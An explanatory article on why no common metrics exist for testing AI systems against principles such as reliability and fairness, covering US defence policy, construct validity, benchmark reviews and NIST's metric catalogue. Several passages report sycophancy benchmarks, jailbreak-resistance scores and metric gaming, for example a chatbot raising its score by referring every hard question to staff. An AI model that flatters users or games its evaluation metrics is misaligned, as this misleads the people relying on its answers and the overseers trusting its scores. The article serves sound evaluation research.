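# Standard metrics for testing AI systems against AI principles

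## AI principles, testing, and why no common metrics were agreed

AI principles are general requirements that governments, companies and international bodies adopt for AI systems, such as reliability, transparency or fairness. Test and evaluation means finding out how far a system meets stated objectives. US agencies often use the term TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Since 2019, advisers to the US government have asked for better measurements of AI systems, and later for common metrics for showing whether a system satisfies a principle, but no agreed set exists. Much of the debate has been about the US military, which adopted principles early and whose testing several outside bodies have examined, but hospitals and banks would face most of the same obstacles.

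### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a system that reads chest scans and marks those that may show a tumour. The hospital's testers run it on 1,000 old scans with diagnoses that doctors have since confirmed, 100 with a tumour and 900 without. The system correctly marks 92 of the 100 and wrongly marks 45 of the 900.

That exercise is a test in the narrow sense used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) defines testing as determining one or more measurable characteristics by a strictly specified procedure that others could repeat. A metric is a defined quantity that testers compute from the results. One metric here is sensitivity, the share of tumours that the system found (92/100, or 92%). Another is the false-positive rate, the share of healthy scans that it marked (45/900, or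 5%).

Verification means checking the system against its written specification. If the contract requires a sensitivity of at least 90%, the system passes. Validation means checking that the system suits its intended use, so the testers need to know the hospital's scanners, its patients and the hours its doctors work. A system can pass verification and fail validation, for instance because the 1,000 old scans came from newer machines than the hospital owns. Evaluation covers everything above, along with methods that need not produce a score, such as interviewing the radiologists who tried the system.

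### Three lists of principles

The US Defense Department adopted five principles in February 2020. They appear in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, and in slightly shortened form they are:

- Responsible: personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
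- Traceable: the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses are subject to testing throughout its life.
- Governable: engineers design systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that the department can disengage or deactivate if they show unintended behaviour.

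The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its own principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. In January 2023, NIST published seven "trustworthiness characteristics" in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The table shows roughly how the lists correspond.

| Subject | Defense Department | OECD | NIST |
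|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the system | Responsible | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Bias and rights | Equitable | Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Fair, with harmful bias managed; privacy-enhanced |
| Openness to inspection | Traceable | Transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Working as intended | Reliable | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
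| Stopping a system | Governable | Within robustness, security and safety | Within safe |
| Benefit to society | No counterpart | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No counterpart |

The principles overlap heavily but draw their boundaries in different places, so a shared set of metrics is less feasible than the overlap suggests. The OECD puts the traceability of data and decisions under accountability, while the Defense Department makes traceability a separate principle. NIST treats accountability and transparency as a single characteristic. An "accountability score" would therefore mean something slightly different to each of the three bodies.

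It is unclear whether the Defense Department's list still applies in 2026. The web page with the 2020 announcement is now in a historical collection, under a warning that its contents may be outdated. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the department has called itself since 2025, issued a memorandum setting out a new AI strategy. In a passage headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Secretary Pete Hegseth ruled out models with ideological "tuning" and models whose usage policies might limit lawful military applications. He also told officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum. The five principles do not appear in it, and Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) called them "conspicuously absent".

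The DOD AI Ethical Principles still appear to be in force on paper, however. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its report *Artificial Intelligence*, which still defined Responsible AI as the approach that "implements DOD AI Ethical Principles". The principles are applied less consistently. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. In four cases, respondents said that no requirement for the project matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, the headings under which it puts the principles into practice, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*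 (2026). Ten projects out of 378 cannot represent the whole department, but four with no matching requirement is a poor result six years after the principles were adopted.

### The call for common metrics

When the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee, drafted the five principles, it knew that the measurements were missing. It consulted more than 100 experts over 15 months and delivered its proposal in October 2019. Besides the principles, its *AI Principles* contained twelve recommendations. The seventh was that defence researchers explore how to craft "appropriate benchmarks for measuring the performance of AI systems", including against human performance. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.) The eighth was to strengthen test and evaluation techniques, adding new infrastructure where existing procedures fell short.

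In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, judged in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* that test methods for older systems could not give assurance that AI would perform as intended. As a result, it wrote, "agencies lack common metrics to assess trustworthiness". The commission wanted NIST to provide a set of standards, performance metrics and tools, and to update it regularly. It also asked how much confidence in the machine is enough in a given circumstance, which no metric can settle by itself.

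The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, then examined AI testing in the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force. Their report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), found that this testing had relied largely on "ad hoc and bespoke" procedures. It found no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and no formal guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office. It recommended standardised test protocols for the major AI risks.

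The National Academies committee found metrics that worked for testing a model in isolation. Its chapter *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes a contractor on Project Maven, a programme that detects objects in military imagery, who had cut the time needed to evaluate a vendor's model from months to hours. But tools of this kind checked a model's accuracy, mostly for models that process images, and did not cover the complete system in which the model would run. An official from the operational test office told the committee that the office's established test designs were insufficient for AI, and repeated the question "How much testing is enough?"

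By March 2025 the request had become more specific. In *Safe and Effective* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked for guidance that would support "testable metrics" for compliance with the department's AI principles. Its example was "equitability", which someone has to translate into performance parameters before testers can use it. CNAS was also more modest than the 2021 commission. It accepted that the procedures might be highly specific to each kind of system, and suggested that testers share case studies to build the kind of institutional knowledge they already have about crewed aircraft.

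In 2026 the department ordered new metrics, but Hegseth tied none of them to the five principles. His strategy calls for measures of deployment speed, operational cycle time, system usage and mission impact, and for benchmarks of "model objectivity" within 90 days.

### Why agreement has not come

The principles are vague, and small changes of wording alter what a tester would have to measure. "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" contains no quantity. The Board had proposed that the department test systems for "safety, security, and robustness", but the department adopted "safety, security, and effectiveness". Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions change, so a test of it has to vary them, whereas a tester could plausibly report effectiveness from trials under the expected conditions. The Board also wanted steps to "avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently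 harm people, but the department settled for steps to "minimize" unintended bias. One harmful bias might count as a failure under the first wording, while the second requires someone to decide how much bias is acceptable before any system can fail. Anyone who picks a number must then show that it measures the intended property, which researchers call construct validity. NIST expects that testing may never fully settle whether systems meet some heavily debated aims, such as ethical behaviour.

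Governments also change what they want. The department announced its 2020 principles as closely aligned with the first Trump administration's policy. Six years later, the second Trump administration kept the label "Responsible AI" but changed what it covers. Comparing a system's error rates across groups of people is a natural test for "equitable", but it does not measure ideological tuning. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders further guidance in support of directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The name of the technology has changed too. A presidential order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of AI. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*,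 points out that researchers typically use that term for hypothetical systems beyond human-level general intelligence. The order leaves existing AI regulations unchanged, but official documents from before and after it use different words for the same systems.

Systems and uses also differ. The department's 378 reported uses of AI include target recognition and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. A sensitivity score suits target recognition but has no obvious meaning for many of the tasks an agent performs. Even for a single system, the same scores can have different implications in different settings. In the hospital's test, one scan in ten showed a tumour, and 92 of the 137 scans that the system marked were real cases, about two in three. If a screening programme used the same system on the general public, perhaps one scan in a hundred would show a tumour. Out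 of 1,000 people, ten would have one, and the system would find about nine. It would also mark 5% of the other 990, about 50 people, so roughly one mark in six would be correct. A doctor should therefore interpret a marked scan quite differently in the two settings, even though the system's sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same in both.

People in different positions also look for different evidence. The National Academies' committee observed that testers set internal conditions for releasing a system, that operators care less about controlled tests than about what happens in the field when a system degrades, and that policymakers want to know the possible consequences before they approve a weapon. The test official who spoke to the committee wanted above all to prevent "intolerable outcomes" and acknowledged that someone would have to define them separately for each system.

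Another obstacle is that testers lack a common vocabulary. NIST gives the example of "red teaming", which broadly means having people attack or provoke a system to find its weaknesses. Some uses of the term in AI conflict both with other uses in AI and with its meaning in other fields. "Reliability" is at least as ambiguous. In the Defense Department's list it is a property of the AI system. In NIST's outline it is also a property of the test, which is reliable if it yields consistent results when repeated. A test can be unreliable even when the system is reliable, so a report that uses one word for both will confuse its readers. Even the National Academies' committee had to work through the terms "trust", "justified confidence", "assurance" and "trustworthiness", and it recommended that the Air Force adopt a definition of assurance. The core terms that NIST proposed to define do not include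 "metric".

Finally, nobody sees the whole system. A model's developer knows how it was made, NIST notes, but is unlikely to know what resellers, service providers and end users will do with it. The end user knows the task and setting but lacks the developer's technical insight. The developer is therefore well placed to verify the system, but only someone who knows its use can validate it. Contracts can keep the two from combining what they know. In GAO's 2026 survey, an Air Force respondent complained that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics, according to a summary in *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, an anonymous news site. CNAS worried about "hidden AI", components that use AI without the testers' or users' knowledge, and wanted contracts to require suppliers to disclose them. More buyers now face this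 problem. US agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, GAO noted in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), where it urged them to collect and apply lessons from past purchases.

### Complexity at three levels

Some of the difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on terminology and shared their files. NIST's outline places this difficulty at three levels, and problems at each level affect the levels above it.

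The lowest level is the individual component. A large machine-learning model is so complex that people struggle to explain or trace any single output, and its training data may be unavailable or too extensive to review. The hospital's doctors can see that the system marked a scan, but they may be unable to tell whether the model responded to the tissue or to a label that one clinic's machines printed on its difficult cases.

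The next level is the technology stack, the set of components that engineers assemble into a product. Engineers usually manage a complicated product by testing each part and then the connections between parts. That works badly when a model's behaviour is hard to predict, because nobody can reason with confidence about its effect on the parts built on top of it. The National Academies' committee heard an example from the autonomous-vehicle safety team at the chip company NVIDIA. Take two neural networks, each with a failure rate of 10⁻ⁿ. If their failures were independent, the chance of both failing together would be the product:

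10⁻ⁿ × 10⁻ⁿ = 10⁻²ⁿ

If two networks each fail once in a thousand cases (n = 3) and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million. But a single cause, such as fog, can make both fail at once. The team knew of no technique for analysing such common causes in deep neural networks, so engineers cannot justify multiplying the two failure rates or combining two good component scores into a system score. NVIDIA's alternative is to pair a network with conventional rule-based software and have a separate module choose between their answers. A joint failure rate of 10⁻²ⁿ is then defensible if engineers can show that the two sides are different and independent enough.

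At the top level, complexity comes from interactions among the system's components and between the system and the people around it. A system that did well in one evaluation may do worse where people use it differently. The commission of 2021 had already noted that people trust machines too much in some contexts and too little in others. Radiologists who come to rely on the software's marks, for example, may look less carefully at unmarked scans. The eight tumours in a hundred that the software misses would then do more damage than tests of the software alone could show.

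The number of situations worth testing also grows quickly. Ten conditions, such as scanner model and patient age band, with four settings each make 4¹⁰ combinations. That is more than a million, and no hospital will test them all. Evaluators have to sample, so their findings are probabilities, and these become outdated as the system or its surroundings change. These difficulties make it tempting to measure whatever is easiest. NIST warns of an organisation that assesses "system security" by examining only the model. Its findings would leave out the infrastructure, and so would not describe the security of the system.

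### The case against a common set

One response is to stop looking for common metrics, because good measurement depends on the use. NIST comes close to that position without arguing for it outright. The high-level standard it proposed in 2025 would prescribe no particular test methods, on the ground that the field is developing too rapidly "to allow for such standardization at this point". This is a reason to delay standardization, and it might not always apply.

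A more lasting reason for the lack of common metrics is a trade-off NIST describes between richness and repeatability. An evaluator who wants to know whether users are satisfied can survey them, or can break satisfaction down into small quantities that a program computes. The program will tend to give more consistent results, but it may miss much of what the evaluator wanted to know, and then the consistency is of little use. A metric that has to work for every system is likely to be narrow in this way.

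NIST would instead standardise the terms, process and documentation used in testing. Testers would share one set of terms, aligned where possible with those of other fields. They would follow a common process of settling objectives with the people affected, deriving requirements, turning these into something measurable, and then measuring it in a way that others can repeat. They would document the results in enough detail for an outsider to interpret them, including what they could not measure, how uncertain and how general the findings are, and why they preferred one objective to another. CNAS would add shared case studies and common, validated simulation tools.

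If one vendor documents sensitivity and another documents the share of marks that were correct, a hospital cannot compare their products, even if both vendors followed the process faithfully. Vendors who choose their own metrics are also likely to choose flattering ones. A partial remedy is to standardize the formulas and leave the thresholds open. Every maker of scan readers could report sensitivity and false-positive rate, calculated the same way, and each hospital could decide what levels to accept. This would provide a common metric within one family of uses, which is much less than the 2021 commission asked for but quite close to what CNAS had in mind.

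Military aviation offers some support for this arrangement. According to the National Academies' committee, Air Force crews trust a new aircraft largely because it has passed a standardised sequence of tests that they have known for decades. The Air Force standardised only the sequence, and each programme office writes the thresholds and evaluation criteria into its own test plan. However, the sequence depends on a clear line between developmental testing, which checks a design against its technical specification, and operational testing, which checks whether ordinary crews can carry out a mission with it. The committee found no such line for AI, because developers retrain models after release and the models then need testing again. It wanted a new operational test before every substantive update to systems that perform safety-critical missions. Hegseth's strategy calls for the latest commercial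 models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release.

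## Turning a principle into something that can be measured

A programme office has to know what quantity a threshold applies to before it can write that threshold into a test plan. Words such as "reliable" and "equitable" do not specify a quantity. Operationalisation is the series of choices that turns a principle into a metric and a test procedure. Most of these choices require judgement, so two careful teams can choose differently and rank the same systems in opposite orders.

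Social scientists have dealt with this problem for more than fifty years, because they study many things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. They call such an abstract property a construct. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI testers should borrow a method from social science that separates the debate about what a word means from the debate about how to measure it. People first settle what the word means in the setting at hand and which observable signs go with it, and then they build instruments such as grading guidelines and scoring rules. Benefit claimants, lawyers and ministers can all debate what the word means, though few of them could spot a questionable assumption in a scoring script.

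AI researchers often build a benchmark without first defining precisely what it should measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms. Both relied on crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. If they decided differently, the score mixes several constructs in unknown proportions.

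### From principle to score

Suppose a government agency wants a chatbot on its website to tell people which benefits they can claim. The agency's AI principles say the chatbot should be reliable.

That principle could mean that the chatbot gives correct answers, that it treats people in the same circumstances alike, that it flags questions it cannot answer, or that it stays online. The agency has to choose and write down a definition of the construct. It might define reliability as the degree to which the chatbot correctly tells claimants what they are entitled to under current rules when they describe their circumstances in ordinary words. This definition leaves out politeness, speed and server failures, and the agency should say so.

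The next step is to choose indicators, the observable signs of the construct. For each answer, a grader could check whether the chatbot named the right benefit, gave the right amount, and mentioned any condition that would disqualify the claimant. The choice of test cases matters as much as the choice of indicators. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a Human Rights Watch finding about Universal Credit, a British benefit that depends on monthly income. If someone received £1,000 in wages on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, the automated system could count both as one month's pay and cut the benefit. A test without claimants paid on irregular dates would miss a similar error in the chatbot.

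The metric is the rule that turns indicators into a number. The agency could count an answer as correct only if the benefit, the amount and the conditions are all right, and report the share of correct answers. It could also give partial credit, but a claimant who is told the right benefit and the wrong amount may still end up in debt.

The test procedure specifies everything else that could change the result. The agency might draw 100 questions at random from last year's telephone enquiries, ask the chatbot each one in five different wordings, and have two benefits advisers grade every answer against written guidelines. Each of these choices can be disputed. People who telephone may be older than people who use a chatbot, so the sample may not represent future users. Advisers know the rules but may not notice which answers claimants would misunderstand. Wallach and colleagues recommend including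 examples and counterexamples in the guidelines and running a pilot to find where graders disagree.

The last step is interpreting the result, where it is easy to claim too much. A score of 92% would support a claim only about enquiries like last year's, in the languages tested, under the rules in force on the day of the test, so it would not justify saying "the chatbot is reliable". The score would also no longer be valid once benefit rates changed. Official guidance gives little help with interpretation. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes both building evaluations and interpreting results from its scope.

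### One set of answers, two rankings

Imagine that the agency runs this test on two chatbots and gets the following results.

| Result | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly all five times | 80 | 60 |
| Questions answered correctly four times out of five | 0 | 40 |
| Questions never answered correctly | 20 | 0 |
| Share of all 500 answers that were correct | 80% | 92% |
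| Share of the 100 questions answered correctly every time | 80% | 60% |

B scores 12 points higher than A on the share of correct answers, with (60 × 5 + 40 × 4) / 500 = 92% against (80 × 5) / 500 = 80%. But A scores 20 points higher on the share of questions answered correctly every time, with 80% against 60%. Both comparisons use the same definition, indicators, questions and grades, and only the formula differs.

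Both formulas are defensible. Most claimants will ask once, and B gives them a better chance of a correct answer. But B might tell two neighbours in the same circumstances different things, which a public body should find hard to accept. A's errors are confined to 20 questions that the agency can identify and send to human staff, while B's could occur in any of 40. If the agency has enough staff to answer those 20, A is probably the better purchase. Otherwise, B will misinform fewer people.

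The agency's definition of "reliable" does not mention equal treatment, so it cannot settle the matter. The agency should decide whether to include it. Jacobs and Wallach make a similar point about competing formulas for fairness, arguing that people who appear to disagree about mathematics are often disagreeing about values.

### Checking that the score measures the construct

Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is a matter of degree and that several kinds of evidence bear on it. One of their cases shows how these kinds of evidence differ. US hospitals used software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The software was meant to find the patients who most needed care, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the future.

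Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Cost lacks content validity as a measure of health because what a patient spends also depends on access to care. The agency's test would lack it if the test covered housing support but left out disability payments. It would also lack it if a bug dropped one indicator from the total, even if the team had chosen every indicator well.

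A measure has discriminant validity if it does not vary with things unrelated to what it is meant to measure. Obermeyer and colleagues, who analysed one of the hospital models, found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Given the racial gap in health in the United States, one might have expected a high share, and the low figure led them to the flaw in using cost. In a subtler example from language models, Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that some scores for mathematical reasoning vary with how often particular numbers appear in the training data. The agency could check whether its graders simply give higher marks to longer answers.

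Predictive validity is a measure's ability to forecast something relevant that did not go into it. The hospital measure failed this check as well, because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. For the chatbot, a higher score should go with fewer claimants being refused after following its advice. Machine-learning engineers routinely test a model on data they held back from training, but that only shows that it can predict more of the same kind of label. Hospital software could pass such a test by forecasting costs perfectly and still be a poor measure of need.

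A measure has convergent validity when it agrees with other measures of the same construct that have already proved sound. Some US school districts rated teachers with a statistical model based on pupils' test scores. One such model gave Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, a low rating despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Such a conflict does not prove which measure is wrong, but someone should investigate it before anyone loses a job. Agreement can also mislead, because two tools that use arrests to estimate the risk of reoffending will tend to agree, and both will miss crimes that led to no arrest.

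Jacobs and Wallach list three further kinds of validity. Face validity means the results look plausible to a knowledgeable person. Hypothesis validity means they support what researchers already know about the construct. Consequential validity concerns what happens to people once an institution starts using the measure. None of this evidence transfers automatically, so if a benefits test worked for pensioners, the agency still needs to check it again before using it for students.

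### How benchmark authors handle these checks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark authors do this work. The study started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those for relevance, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read the 522 papers and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded how its authors had defined, tested, scored and interpreted what they wanted to measure.

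| Step | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Definition | 78.2% of papers defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Tasks | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones |
| Choice of questions | 12.3% relied solely on data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part |
| Scoring | 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with a set answer |
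| Comparison of systems | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Interpretation | 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it should |

Multiplying the figures in the first row shows that only about 41% of all the benchmarks used a written definition that is widely agreed. Alignment is the area closest to AI principles, and its benchmarks often used contested definitions, such as that of "harmlessness".

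The figures are approximate. Two reviewers who read a random sample of 46 papers agreed moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops in 2024. Still, the reviewers would have to be badly wrong for statistical testing to be much more common than the 16% they found. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

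Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, with a checklist for each. Authors should:

- define the phenomenon, including what they exclude, and measure its parts separately
- control for unrelated skills, such as the ability to produce a required format
- choose questions that represent the whole range of the task
- explain the limits of any dataset they reuse
- check whether models have already seen the questions in training, and keep some questions back
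- report sample sizes and uncertainty
- analyse the errors that models make
- justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

Bean and colleagues try the list on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It does well on definition and on the diversity of its questions. But solving the problems takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning. Models also did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the originals were in their training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics but are more cautious about using it as evidence of "logical reasoning", which is a broader claim.

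### Safety scores that followed general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied discriminant validity to AI safety. They suspected that many safety benchmarks largely measured how capable a model was. If so, a company could train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and put them on a common scale in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then computed the first principal component (PC₁), the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. Each model's position along it became its capability score:

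capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Finally, they correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising models that outperform people | 88.8% |
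| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The ability benchmarks had a mean correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by comparison ETHICS and TruthfulQA looked like two more tests of ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem, and that plausible arguments were a poor way to tell which ones did.

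Their most useful case for a writer of standards concerns calibration, the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. One common metric, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and what turned out to be true. Another, root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, compares stated confidence only with the actual rate of correct answers at that confidence. Lower is better for both. For answers given with the same confidence, the two are related as follows:

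Brier score = (RMS calibration error)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A chatbot that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both have an RMS calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, a difference due entirely to accuracy. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for RMS calibration error. A regulator who compared models by Brier score would mostly learn which model was more accurate. The score is still useful for comparing ways to calibrate a single model, where accuracy may hardly change.

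A high correlation makes a rise in the score weak evidence of any special effort on safety, but the benchmark may still be valid. Understanding the rules is part of giving reliable benefits advice, so a good test of the chatbot probably should favour capable models. A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge; a column of random numbers would have one too.

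The coefficients are now dated, since they describe models such as Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and Ren and colleagues wanted regular reassessment as training techniques changed. Later work has continued to use the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats benchmark scores as noisy measurements of a hidden ability. Several benchmarks for mathematical reasoning should then share a signal (convergent validity) that is distinguishable from the signals of other abilities (discriminant validity). Bean and colleagues also mention such techniques, but consider them less applicable to a single benchmark.

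### What a candidate metric has to do

A metric for an AI principle should first of all measure the stated construct. This requires a written definition and evidence of the kinds described above. Wallach and colleagues want a higher standard of evidence where the stakes are high. The agency needs more evidence to replace its telephone advisers than to add a search box.

The metric should also give repeatable results. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 on one of the teacher-rating models and 96 the following year. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. The agency can run its whole test twice in a week, with the same chatbot but different graders, and compare the scores. Some of the difference will come from chance and from disagreement between graders.

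The test has to separate good systems from bad ones. If every chatbot on the market scores 98%, the test may be valid and still not help a buyer choose between them. A simple check is to plant a fault. For example, the agency could load one chatbot with last year's benefit rates. If its score barely falls, the questions are too easy or too few of them involve amounts.

Evaluators also need to report the conditions under which a score applies. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021) proposed specifying the property, the metric, the measurement method and their characteristics each time. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022) shows why this matters, using the example of software that finds vehicles in overhead images. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms can overwhelm a user who has to decide quickly. In long-term surveillance,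 there is time to check alarms, and a missed vehicle matters more. A buyer who sees only one combined score cannot tell which system suits which mission.

Readers also have to understand the number. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary* reports that panellists at a 2021 workshop wanted metrics to be simple, easy to explain, additive (the results for two sets sum to the result for both combined) and on a ratio scale, where twice the number means twice the amount. A count of wrong answers has all of these properties, but a five-star rating is not on a ratio scale because four stars are not twice as good as two.

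Many otherwise good metrics take too much staff time to use. If two advisers each spend three minutes on each of 500 answers, one round of grading takes 50 hours, and the agency would need another round whenever the rules or the model changed. Multiple-choice questions would take almost no time to grade, but they don't resemble the questions claimants ask. Bean and colleagues suggest choosing fewer questions more carefully instead. A small set that represents the task well can be more valid than a large one that does not.

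The hardest requirement is that the metric remain valid when used as a target. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Teachers whose jobs depended on pupils' test scores began to "teach to the test". In an example from Turri and colleagues, Facebook wanted to encourage social connection and measured it by time on the platform and interactions with posts. Its algorithm learned to show people posts that upset or angered them, so the engagement metrics may have improved while the goal suffered. Even without cheating, developers who keep the techniques that raise a popular benchmark's score gradually fit their models to that benchmark.

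If the agency pays its supplier by the share of correct answers and doesn't count questions that the chatbot refers to staff, the supplier can raise the score by having the chatbot refer every difficult question. The agency could publish the referral rate beside the score, keep its questions secret and replace them often. It should also repeat the check on predictive validity, because if the score rises and the number of refused applications doesn't fall, the metric has stopped working. Ren and colleagues doubt that rules about proper use are enough. They note that Google DeepMind reported one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only as a comparison. They prefer metrics whose formulas rule out easy ways to improve the score, as RMS calibration error does by leaving out accuracy.

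### Principles that resist numbers

Some people object that the most important principles cannot be reduced to numbers, and that trying to do so replaces them with something narrower. This objection has support among measurement specialists. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, sorts principles into technical ones such as robustness, socio-technical ones such as algorithmic fairness, and social ones such as accountability. It says that metrics can help to operationalise the first two kinds, but does not extend the claim to the third. At the 2021 workshop, Madeleine Clare Elish of Google described trust as a relationship and not a quantity, and warned against quantifying too soon.

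The objection is a good reason to reject a bad metric, but it does not excuse an agency from producing evidence. NIST counts a qualitative judgement as an evaluation if it rests on documented criteria and a clear method. Elish studied Sepsis Watch, a hospital system that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, by shadowing a nurse who used it. The nurse passed the system's estimate to a doctor, who then told the nurse how to treat the patient. An observer on the ward might see warnings get lost along the way, which an accuracy score would not reveal.

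For the benefits chatbot, accountability could mean that a claimant who received wrong advice can get it corrected. The agency could follow 20 such claimants through the complaints process, ask each the same questions, and have two assessors judge every case independently against written criteria. The assessors would report where they disagreed and what they could not find out. Margaret Burnett, who chaired the workshop panel, pointed out that qualitative methods can reveal problems nobody had thought to ask about, but are worse for comparing systems. The agency could not use 20 case histories to determine whether A or B is more accountable to within a few points, but it could learn that no official has the authority to correct the chatbot's mistakes, and could act on that without a score.

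## Catalogues and test suites that match metrics to principles

Agencies can use existing metrics instead of designing every metric themselves. Several public bodies keep catalogues that sort metrics and test methods by principle. Other groups have built test suites, software packages that run a fixed set of tests and report the results under each principle. Both save testers a lot of work, but there is often little evidence that a given test belongs under the principle it is assigned to.

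### How NIST's catalogue works

NIST runs the AI Metrology Center, an online catalogue of metrics and measurement methods. A measurement method is a procedure that produces evidence, such as a benchmark, a user survey or a simulated attack. Each entry gives a short definition, references, the stages of a system's life at which the metric or method is useful, and one or more tags for NIST's trustworthiness characteristics. Many entries also link to software.

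The entry for "Equal Opportunity", for example, describes a metric that checks whether people who ought to get a positive outcome are equally likely to get it whatever group they belong to. The entry has the tags "Fair" and "Valid & Reliable". The metric applies at four stages, from collecting data to monitoring a system in use, and the entry's one reference is a 2021 survey of research on fairness.

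The catalogue has eight tags, while NIST's framework has seven characteristics, apparently because the catalogue splits "fair, with harmful bias managed" into "Fair" and "Accurate & Bias-Managed". As a result, GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, has a tag that mentions bias.

Anyone can propose an entry by describing one metric or method in a short structured file and posting it on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where reviewers discuss it in public. NIST estimates that this takes about half an hour with its online guide and requires no programming. The process is new, so it is too early to tell how strict the reviewers will be. NIST states that listing a metric does not mean the agency has endorsed it, validated it or found it suitable.

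### What the catalogue contains

In late November 2026 the catalogue had 146 entries, made up of 82 metrics and 64 measurement methods. Many entries have several tags, so each column of the table adds up to more than the number of separate entries.

| Tag | All entries | Without the seven general methods | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid & Reliable | 66 | 59 | 33 |
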